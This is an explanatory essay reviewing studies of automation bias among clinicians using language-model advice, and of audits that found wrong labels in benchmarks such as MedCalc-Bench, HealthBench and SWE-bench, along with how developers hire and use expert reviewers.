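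Training experts to use language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of a model's output. (*Automation bias* is the uncritical acceptance of automated advice.) Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received sound recommendations for every case and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with serious errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. If scores on the three sound cases were unaffected, the gap on the faulty ones was about 23 points. Some of that gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather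 than the effect of bad advice. A third group without any advice would have shown how much came from being misled.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied model errors that arose naturally. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

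That is a good trade for a clinic, but a developer who wants expert corrections would be most interested in the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them, so a developer who kept only the final answers would have lost about a third of these corrections. In 23 of the 48 cases, the physician thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, and these cases accounted for 15 of the 17 reversals. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. The researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of this difference.

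Other results are less worrying. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time, and some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two sessions held two weeks apart. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which each pathologist worked both with and without a model. In 9.1% of 5,264 assisted readings, the diagnosis changed from wrong to right, and improvements outnumbered losses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, where a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But those physicians could draw on the consultation itself, while someone who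 reviews training data has only the message and the draft.

Reviewers notice many errors and miss many others, and the share they notice varies so much between studies that a hospital has to measure its own rate rather than rely on a published figure.

### HealthBench and the answers physicians couldn't improve

Even an attentive reviewer adds little if the model already writes better answers than she does. OpenAI reported evidence of this in May 2025 with HealthBench, a test used in several of the training experiments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and 26 specialties, with about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

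OpenAI checked this grader on 34 criteria that recur in many conversations. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), two or more physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion for each of 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, giving 60,896 judgements in all. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. Both scores are higher than the 0.672 that *MeditronFO* (2026) found when it scored each physician against the others who had judged the same item. Physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the items.

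So the grader was about as good as a physician on those 34 criteria. But most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, and the check didn't cover them. This omission might matter, because *MeditronFO* found that, as a grader, Gemma-4-31B gave scores 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on the shared criteria but was more lenient on the criteria for individual conversations.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers, some unaided and some starting from a model's answer. The unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians improved the answers from September 2024 models, but they did not raise the scores of answers from April 2025 models, including o3 and GPT-4.1.

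Two randomised trials with a different marking scheme give some support to one reading, that expert review stopped adding value in about seven months. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, and the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases with a model customised for collaboration. Clinicians who worked with it averaged 82 to 85%, compared with 75% with ordinary resources, but the model alone did at least as well. Physicians marked the answers in this trial without knowing who or what had written them, so bias in a model grader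 can't explain the result.

Alternatively, the rubric may miss what experts contribute. The ophthalmologists mostly took things out, but HealthBench's physician-written rubrics mostly reward inclusion, so deleting clutter earns few points. The ophthalmologists also added details that a general rubric could hardly contain. One corrected the instruction to fast for six hours before surgery, because cataract operations usually need only local anaesthesia and two hours are enough. A change that suits one hospital's routine may earn no points. OpenAI also acknowledged that physicians don't normally write chatbot-style answers.

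*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) gives independent, though indirect, reason to doubt such rubrics. It had a model examine the criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, and the model flagged 65.4% of them as misaligned or rigid. Being flagged by a model doesn't show that a criterion is bad, let alone that it would have penalised a physician's edit.

Both readings are probably right in part. By late 2024, models were already better than most physicians at producing a thorough analysis of a complete written case, and current models are much stronger. But an average score can hide the rare, dangerous errors that review is meant to catch. Suppose a chatbot's replies to 100 messages are perfect except for one that leaves out the ambulance, which would score 0.74 on the nurse's rubric. If she corrects it, the average rises by less than 0.003. No experiment of OpenAI's size would detect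 that difference, though it could be the only one that matters to the patient. To test whether review still adds value, researchers would need to count dangerous errors before and after it.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Everything so far concerns reviewers who learned their job without a model. If they stop practising without one, they may get worse at catching errors, and a hospital might not notice because its nurses would agree with the model more and more.

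Experience seems to protect reviewers. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the model. A nurse who has only approved suggested levels might never gain that protection. Drafts may also change what experts believe. One of the ophthalmologists told Sharma and colleagues that the model's answers "can manipulate our thinking". Changing an opinion is different from losing a skill, though, and the model's opinion may sometimes be better.

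These experiments tested people over one or two sessions, and a skill would take longer than that to fade. Measuring the loss requires testing the same professionals without the model before and after months of use, ideally alongside colleagues who never used it. The hospital could do this cheaply by sending each nurse a few messages every month with no suggested level and having a cardiologist label the same messages. Any decline would show up over time, and the developer would also get labels that no model has influenced.

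### Better ways to organise a review

Asking experts for their judgement before showing them the draft is meant to reduce anchoring. Everett and colleagues tested the order with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists answered first and still abandoned some correct answers.

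If the aim is good care today, there is little reason to insist on this order. The case is stronger for training data, because the developer can keep the nurse's first answer even if she changes it after seeing the model's level, and can send every disagreement to a cardiologist. Duolingo did something similar for a dataset about what a sentence reveals of its speaker. To reduce anchoring, annotators labelled sentences before anyone considered the model's output (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The company didn't test this against ordinary review.

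A nurse can record an urgency level in a moment before opening the draft, but writing a full reply first would use up the time that review was meant to save. The nurse could instead note the urgency level and the one thing the reply must say, then open the draft.

Developers also have to keep the expert's answer out of the model's input. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model received the clinician's diagnoses along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. Its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when its input left them out. Agreement produced this way is not independent confirmation of the clinician's diagnoses.

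Adding a second reviewer doesn't remove this difficulty, because seeing the same draft pulls both reviewers in the same direction. If each missed 40% of the faults independently, only 16% would get past both, but more get past when the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The second nurse therefore helps most if she sees neither the model's level nor her colleague's.

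Reserving her for messages on which nurses are likely to disagree would save time, but those messages are hard to identify. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements in the HealthBench data from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their AUC was 0.58, little better than guessing. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement, so a few eccentric reviewers don't explain it. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving both nurses the patient's age and history might therefore settle some disagreements with less work than getting a third opinion.

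Planted errors can show how much a reviewer misses. The trials with faulty ChatGPT advice used them to measure over-reliance, and a hospital could do the same in routine work. Suppose it hides 20 messages with wrong levels among the month's drafts, and the nurse catches 14 of them along with 35 real faults. Her catch rate is 70%, so there were probably about 50 real faults, and about 15 are still in the data. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Invented errors are likely to be more obvious, in which case more than 15 real faults remain. The hospital also has to remove the six planted errors she missed before training on the data. Knowing that some drafts contain planted errors might also keep her alert, but these trials weren't designed to test that.

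Direct experimental evidence supports warnings as a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the whole package, so it doesn't show which part helped. The traffic light can only warn of errors that the other models recognise. If they all share a gap in their knowledge, it will show green, and a reviewer may then be less careful than without the light.

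It is less clear whether a written critique helps. Everett and colleagues' customised model compared its own reasoning with the clinician's and criticised both. Clinicians gained more from it than Goh and colleagues' physicians had gained from an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. The critiques may not explain the difference, because Everett and colleagues' participants had more experience with such tools and no group used the customised model without the critiques. The dermatologists' response to apparently supportive sources suggests that extra explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A critique that argues against the draft seems safer than one that defends it, though that is a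 guess.

Finally, reviewers need enough time. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images they showed pathologists. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the model, and when they followed wrong advice, their answers were further from the truth. They didn't abandon correct judgements more often, however. A daily limit on drafts per nurse is a sensible response, although the experiment tested time pressure, not a daily limit. The hospital could set the limit by trial, lowering it whenever nurses start to catch a smaller share of planted errors.

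## Audits of benchmarks built with generated labels

Nobody knows in advance which labels in a published dataset are wrong, so researchers have to work out the answers again and compare them with the stored labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) does this for MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes. The benchmark has 1,047 test items and about 10,000 training items, whose labels other researchers use as rewards in reinforcement learning. A wrong label can therefore lower a good model's score or train a new model to repeat the mistake.

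### From patient note to wrong label

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, built the benchmark around 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that doctors use. They produced most of the labels in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 matched patients' notes to calculators that suited them.
2. GPT-4 extracted the facts that each calculator needs, such as age or blood sodium, and medical professionals checked and corrected them.
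3. A script for each calculator turned those facts into a score.

The professionals who checked the data had therefore already missed the extraction errors that Ye and colleagues found. They were correcting GPT-4's values rather than extracting their own, so anchoring may explain some of what they missed. The team found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so it used templates to produce notes for ten and had clinicians write them for the other eleven.

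One of the notes describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause of the acidity. Albumin is a blood protein, and the note doesn't give its level. It does give his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, and GPT-4 recorded that number as his albumin. The script then calculated:

- anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30
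- correction = 2.5 × (4 − albumin) = 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75
- label = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75

An albumin level of 17.1 is impossible, since a normal level is about 4. The right answer is that the note doesn't contain enough information. The error also hides the danger, because it turns an uncorrected gap of 30, which is far above normal, into −2.75. The benchmark accepts answers within 5% of the label, so a model earns the point if it uses the haemoglobin level as albumin and loses it if it answers that the albumin level is missing.

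The other two steps also introduced errors. One item applied a sodium correction for high blood sugar to a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, and the script lowered her sodium value from 141 to 139.4. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one value twice.

A faulty script can make every label for its calculator wrong, whereas an extraction error affects only one label. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the benchmark's code. One misspelling, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. The author worked alone and used language models to help compare the code with clinical sources, so a clinician should confirm the corrections. An expert with a few hours would probably fix more labels by checking the 55 scripts than by rereading notes.

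### Two automated rounds and one with physicians

Ye and colleagues began with an automated audit to see whether the benchmark needed closer attention. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read each test item's note, question, old label, extracted values and scoring rule. It judged every label five times, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. They found 279 likely errors (26.6% of items) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician examined seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with the model on all seven, but this is weak evidence because he could see the model's criticism.

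Next, Gemini recalculated the scores from only the note and the question. It could search the web, run code, or answer that the score wasn't computable. The researchers recorded a new label if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. Of the 887 items that got new labels, 220 differed from the old label by more than 5%, and another 66 had no computable answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set, so the researchers claim that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or not computable.

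The true share could well be higher, because this figure counts the 160 items without a new label as correct. It could also be lower, because the figure counts Gemini as right whenever it disagreed with the old label. The similar totals from the two rounds provide only limited reassurance, because the same model did both. If it misunderstood a scoring rule, it could repeat the mistake in all ten runs.

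Three physicians who co-wrote the audit then labeled 50 of the 286 disputed items. Ye and colleagues ranked the disputed items by how much the old and new labels differed, sampled from that list, and gave each sampled item to one physician in a suitable specialty. The physicians saw neither label and could answer that a score couldn't be computed. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 items (74%, 95% confidence interval 60 to 84%), and the old labels matched on 10 (20%, 95% confidence interval 11 to 33%).

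The 20% applies only to items that the researchers had picked for disagreement. If the 50 items were typical of all 286 disputed ones, and the other 761 old labels were all correct, about 78% of the old labels would be correct. Among the less disputed items, more than 20% of the old labels may be correct. But some of the 761 are probably wrong, because GPT-4 and Gemini can make the same mistake. The physicians checked none of the 761, so the audit can't show how often that happened. Checking a random sample of them would have given an estimate.

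The physicians' answers are also uncertain. Only one physician saw each item, so some of the 13 disagreements with the new labels may be the physician's error or a reasonable difference of opinion. The rules for agreement also changed between rounds. For whole-number scores below 20, a one-point difference counted as agreement in the comparison with physicians, but as a likely error in the recomputation if it exceeded 5%. Some of the 286 disputes may therefore be too small to matter.

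The physicians labelled fewer than 5% of the test items, but when their answers showed that Gemini consistently misapplied a scoring rule, the researchers also revised Gemini's labels for other items that used the rule.

### What the corrections changed

Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 items. The models' answers scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Gemini had produced most of the corrected labels, so a model that made the same mistakes as Gemini would be marked correct for them. The physicians preferred the new labels, which makes it credible that the old labels understated the models' accuracy, but the exact size of the difference is less certain.

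The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items in the same order. They rewarded one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 physician-labelled cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%, which is 13.5 points higher.

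The gain is largest on these cases because the two sets of labels differ most there. It was 8.7 points on the 887 items, graded against Gemini's labels, and about one point on three other medical test sets. The published confidence interval for the 13.5-point gain, 10.6 to 16.6, is probably too narrow. It seems to reflect variation between successive versions of the trained models but not the uncertainty from having only 50 cases, where each case counts for two points. The direction of the result is more certain, because the new labels did better at all nine combinations of training settings the researchers tried.

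Some of the gain may come from learning when not to answer. The instructions allowed both copies to reply "unknown". None of the old labels rewarded this reply, but 5.7% of the new training labels did. Ye and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of better numbers.

No physician wrote or corrected the labels used in this training run, so the experiment shows that better generated labels can train a better model. The physicians showed which set of labels was better, and they needed only 50 cases because the difference was so large.

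### Errors in tests that people wrote or checked

Human work can contain errors on a similar scale. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, using hidden tests from the software's developers to check each fix. In 2024 OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. It explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

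At least six engineers at OpenAI examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required more than the problem description asked for. Others failed correct fixes over details, such as not including a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. The 2024 reviewers had looked for this kind of fault and still missed it. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training and could recite the original fixes, which makes a benchmark less useful even if every label is right.

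OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its own audit also found many broken tasks in that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups then reviewed them. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. The engineers judged each task themselves before reading the automated analysis. They were more than twice as likely as the agents to report that a test would let an incomplete fix pass. The Stack reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026.

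Audits can also find few errors in generated tests. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write more than 2,000 questions with answers, and dropped any that a panel of three other models rejected or disagreed on. Ambarwati, who had taught science for ten years, reviewed 240 of them. She found no wrong answers and only four questions that missed the point of the teaching standard they were meant to test. She could see the answers as she judged them, and the sample left out many of the standards, so it may not represent the whole set. The benchmark also had no diagrams or tasks that required interpreting data, and checking the answers one by one would not reveal this gap.

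| Benchmark | Items that experts examined | Faults they found | Faults as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | 50 strongly disputed | 40 | About 22%, if the 50 are typical of disputed items and the rest are sound |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 249 | At least 34% |
| School science | 240 from all subject areas | No wrong answers, 4 off the standard | Uncertain, but probably low |

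The table can't show whether people or models make better tests, because the auditors chose items in different ways and found different kinds of faults, such as overly strict coding tests and miscalculated medical scores. Medical professionals had also checked MedCalc-Bench, so it isn't a purely generated set. The difficulty of the task probably matters more than who wrote the answers. A short question about school science has a well-known answer, while a medical score can depend on a dozen facts scattered through a long note.

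### Version numbers

Once someone corrects a benchmark, old and new scores are no longer comparable. MedCalc-Bench's makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and a separate "Verified" edition the next month. When Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Better labels don't explain all of this difference, because version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and their annotations. Anthropic had reported 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. Ye and colleagues infer that it used version 1.0. If so, comparing that figure with another company's score on version 1.2 would be misleading.

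A developer can avoid this confusion by keeping every old version available, listing what changed in each new one, and rerunning older models on the new version. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) state in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* that they used release 1.0.7 of the Verified edition, and they run their main comparisons only on that release. Epoch AI now displays "Flawed" beside the name of SWE-bench Verified, which at least warns anyone who looks up a score.

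Corrected labels can still depend on unstated assumptions. In one item that Zhong and colleagues discuss, the task is to calculate the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain. The patient is 47, has diabetes and high blood pressure, and takes the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. The reference score is 5, which assumes that taking the drug proves the patient has high cholesterol. Their system didn't make that inference and gave 4, which they count as an error. But doctors often prescribe such drugs to middle-aged people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so a clinician could defend either score. Stating the assumption in the benchmark would at least make the question clear.

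### When the rules change

Correct labels can also go out of date, as happened with the lung-cancer questions. Ye and colleagues give the example of methadone, an opioid whose dose doctors convert to a morphine equivalent to judge the risk of overdose. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, and the current guidance multiplies by 4.7. The morphine equivalent of 70 mg a day has therefore dropped from 840 mg to 329 mg. Some states still publish the older factors, so the correct label depends on the place as well as the date.

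Some of these changes are easy to make in MedCalc-Bench because it keeps the extracted facts separate from the scoring scripts. When the methadone factor changes, someone can edit one script and recalculate every affected label without rereading a note. This works only if the new rule uses the same facts. Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections replace MELD-Na, a score for the severity of liver disease, with MELD 3.0. The newer formula also needs the patient's sex and albumin level, so someone has to go back to the notes if either value wasn't extracted.

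The hospital's urgency levels are harder to update, because they come from a nurse's judgement and not from a formula. If its cardiologists decide to see certain palpitations on the same day, the hospital first has to find the labels that the decision affects. A dated sign-off would make this possible. For each label, the hospital could record

- who approved it, and when
- which version of the hospital's rules that person applied
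- the reason for the level
- whether the person saw a model's answer first

When the palpitations rule changes, the hospital can retrieve every label that relied on the old version and ask a cardiologist to review those messages. It should leave them out of training and scoring until they have been reviewed. Ye and colleagues recommend version histories and written assumptions. Attaching an expert's dated approval to each label goes beyond their recommendation, and none of these audits tested it. The main drawback is a little extra time for each label, which the hospital would make up the first time it avoided reviewing the entire set.

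An approval should also lapse when someone edits the item. If a developer adds the patient's age to a message, the nurse's approval covers only the old message, even if the level stays the same.

### Items with no answer

Ye and colleagues propose keeping unanswerable items and relabelling them "N/A", so that models get credit for recognising them. These items make up 7.4% of their new test labels. The hospital needs such items too, because if a patient writes only "it's happening again", the chatbot should ask what "it" is before assigning a level.

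Giving the chatbot credit for abstaining can lead it to abstain too often. A single accuracy figure can hide this, so the hospital should report separately how often the chatbot declines to answer when it has enough information and how often it answers when it doesn't.

Some items need a clearer question instead of an "N/A" label. The physicians found notes covering weeks or months of treatment, paired with a question that didn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the patient's worst point or at discharge. Each choice could give a different correct answer. An expert who can edit the question can fix this by adding a date.

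## How developers use experts in practice: interviews and published accounts

Professionals examined the faulty items in MedCalc-Bench and SWE-bench Verified before approving them, but many developers check much less. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 US organisations between May and August 2024, including 19 who built generative models or products and 10 who specialised in responsible AI. The interviewees described using generated data at nearly every stage of development, from the text on which models first train to the scores for finished answers. Usually, someone checked the data by looking through some of it, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

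Looking through the data does catch some faults. One practitioner testing a model for cultural stereotypes found that every simulated response was about tacos, because a single example about Mexican food had slipped into the prompt. Anyone could notice that, but only someone who knows triage would notice a plausible but wrong urgency level on a patient's message.

Practitioners rarely brought in an expert. A few ran small studies with specialists such as doctors, and one who worked on medical images asked a resident doctor whether they looked realistic. Another practitioner's team treated examples as high quality if the generator's own confidence score was above 90%, although the practitioner recognised that this was circular. Some liked synthetic data partly because it let them avoid using experts. One could produce advanced maths and science examples without recruiting mathematicians or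 scientists. Another explained that a security expert might need 45 minutes to produce a single test case by hand.

Deadlines also led practitioners to check less than they knew they should, and they hoped to deal with quality later if time allowed. One said that several attempts to document synthetic data better had failed because they didn't fit the team's pace.

Anonymous interviews are a good way to learn about skipped checks, which companies are unlikely to disclose. They can't show how common these practices are or how many errors get through as a result. The practitioners were all in the United States and worked mostly with text, using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before rubric rewards became common. Newer generators probably make fewer absurd mistakes, and the remaining errors are harder to see, so a quick look would be less useful.

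### Silver, golden and super-golden data

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Adoption in Data Curation Workflows*, watched 12 Google employees work with a spreadsheet and a programming notebook that had a language model built in. The study took place in late 2024. The participants spoke of three grades of data:

- *golden* sets, which people label carefully
- *silver* sets, which consist mostly of models' labels
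- *super-golden* sets, which a mixed team labels with particular care

Teams need the third grade because a model may now do about as well as the people who label golden sets. When the model and the labelers disagree, the golden label doesn't show which is right. One engineer said that deciding takes "a higher authority of human rater", and that even 500 examples take a long time. These raters were a mix of product managers, policy makers and engineers, who know what the company wants but aren't necessarily experts in the subject. The hospital would need cardiologists to label a super-golden set.

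The models gave some specialists more influence. A policy analyst who had defined labelling rules used to wait weeks for annotators to apply them. With a model, the analyst could test a definition on the data almost at once. But another participant recognised a false summary only because they had spent time reading the data before models took over, and warned that a new team might not notice such an error.

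Qian and colleagues studied only Google and deliberately left out people who work with specialised material such as medical data. The terms "golden set" and "silver set" have since spread beyond the company. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) lists both among the standard approaches, and describes human annotation as preferable where a task needs specialised knowledge that models lack. *CroissantMiner* (2026) released unreviewed descriptions of 500 datasets, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning not to treat them as equal to the human-checked set. Such a warning is useful as long as it stays with the data when others reuse it.

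### Where the expert's decision takes effect

Developers' own accounts are more detailed than the interviews, but companies choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with clinicians on replies to people in distress. *MeditronFO* is an academic project that trains medical models and publishes all its data and code. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports on HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* covers classifying advertisements.

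| Project | What experts decide | What they don't decide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sensitive conversations | Some ideal answers, and ratings of finished ones | The final wording of the behaviour guides, and the routine scores |
| *MeditronFO* | The prompts that generate the questions | The individual questions and answers |
| HealthBench Professional | The conversations and the rubrics | What OpenAI does with the results |
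| Google's ad classifier | The labels of selected cases | Which cases they see |

For the work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating them for safety, or giving general advice. OpenAI doesn't report how many did each task, so most may have written nothing that a model trained on. The most influential texts were probably the "taxonomies", guides that describe sensitive conversations and the replies OpenAI wants or doesn't want. OpenAI uses them for both training and measurement. It built them and had outside experts review them, but its account doesn't cover what happens when a clinician objects to a definition.

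Clinicians also rated more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much larger improvement on mental health, with the share of acceptable answers rising from 27.3% to 92.6% and failures falling by about 90%. But models graded those answers, and the comparison was with an earlier version of GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so the clinicians' ratings can't confirm the models' scores. Clinicians could have checked those scores by marking a random sample of the answers that the models graded.

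Pairs of clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. How good that is depends on the share of answers that were undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If a fifth were, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

In *MeditronFO*, four clinicians rewrote the prompts before the model gpt-oss-120b generated about 340,000 questions with answers. The original prompt told the model to avoid outdated treatments. The clinicians narrowed this instruction because an older treatment may be the best one available in poorer settings. A clinician who only accepted or rejected finished questions might never have noticed the problem, since the missing treatments wouldn't have appeared in any of them. The clinicians also removed wording that assumed an American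 setting, asked for more detail on how each illness had developed, and excluded low-quality guidelines.

After that, models did nearly everything. gpt-oss-120b answered each multiple-choice question up to eight times, and the researchers dropped the question if no answer matched the stored one. But the same model had also supplied the stored answers for the generated questions, so this filter can catch inconsistency but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

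One clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected ten. Because the sample was small, the true share of bad items could have been from about 9 to 28%. The researchers then changed the process to prevent the errors the clinician had found. For the final version they used two model judges, which flagged 9.7 to 12.2% of the items they sampled. Those judges had found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented facts), so their figure is an unreliable estimate of how many errors remain.

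It is also unclear how much the clinicians' prompts improved the trained models, because the researchers didn't compare the old prompts with the new ones. Instead, they removed whole datasets. Removing any one of the three generated datasets made little measurable difference to medical test scores, while removing the questions from existing public datasets clearly lowered them. Some of those public questions came from the same collections as the tests, which may explain part of the gap.

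Physicians wrote the rubrics for the original HealthBench, but models wrote most of the conversations, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out. For HealthBench Professional, physicians wrote both, and physicians adjudicated the items in several stages. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark has 525 cases, each with its own rubric. Physicians who write cases may still leave out the unusual details that real people include. *ClinConsensus* reduces that risk by drawing its 2,500 Chinese cases from records of real practice.

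OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, as set up in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. If that result is right, physicians now contribute more by deciding what counts as a good answer than by writing one.

Before releasing the product in April 2026, OpenAI had physicians test 6,924 conversations. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, all but about 28. According to HLTH (2026), the company also said that physician advisers review responses "every few minutes". These figures show that physicians review many answers, but not whether a physician's objection can delay a release or change the training data.

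Google's method uses far fewer expert decisions. A model first labels advertisements, for instance as clickbait or not. The process then repeatedly selects the examples most worth labeling, experts label them, and developers train the model on those labels. In experiments, fewer than 500 examples replaced 100,000, while the model's agreement with experts rose by up to 65%. That is the best result on a narrow task, and medical urgency is harder to judge than clickbait. Experts also can't label cases that the process never selects, so a hospital that copied the method would still need some random review.

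### The market for expert work

Many AI companies find their experts through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that supply programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most contractors earn nothing like a full day at that rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or twenty minutes of the advertised lawyer's time. (The clinicians who worked on *MeditronFO* were unpaid volunteers.)

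Experts' work now includes writing rubrics as well as answers. No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes one good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a woman it calls Katya, who took up this work after AI had automated much of her job in content marketing. On a Mercor project with several hundred others, where a single task took hours, she wrote questions users might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal.

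Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't tell Katya what the data was for. The project paused two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor later offered her another project, with an induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing. This is one person's account, and other projects may be better run, but Bianet also describes even highly qualified contractors as expendable.

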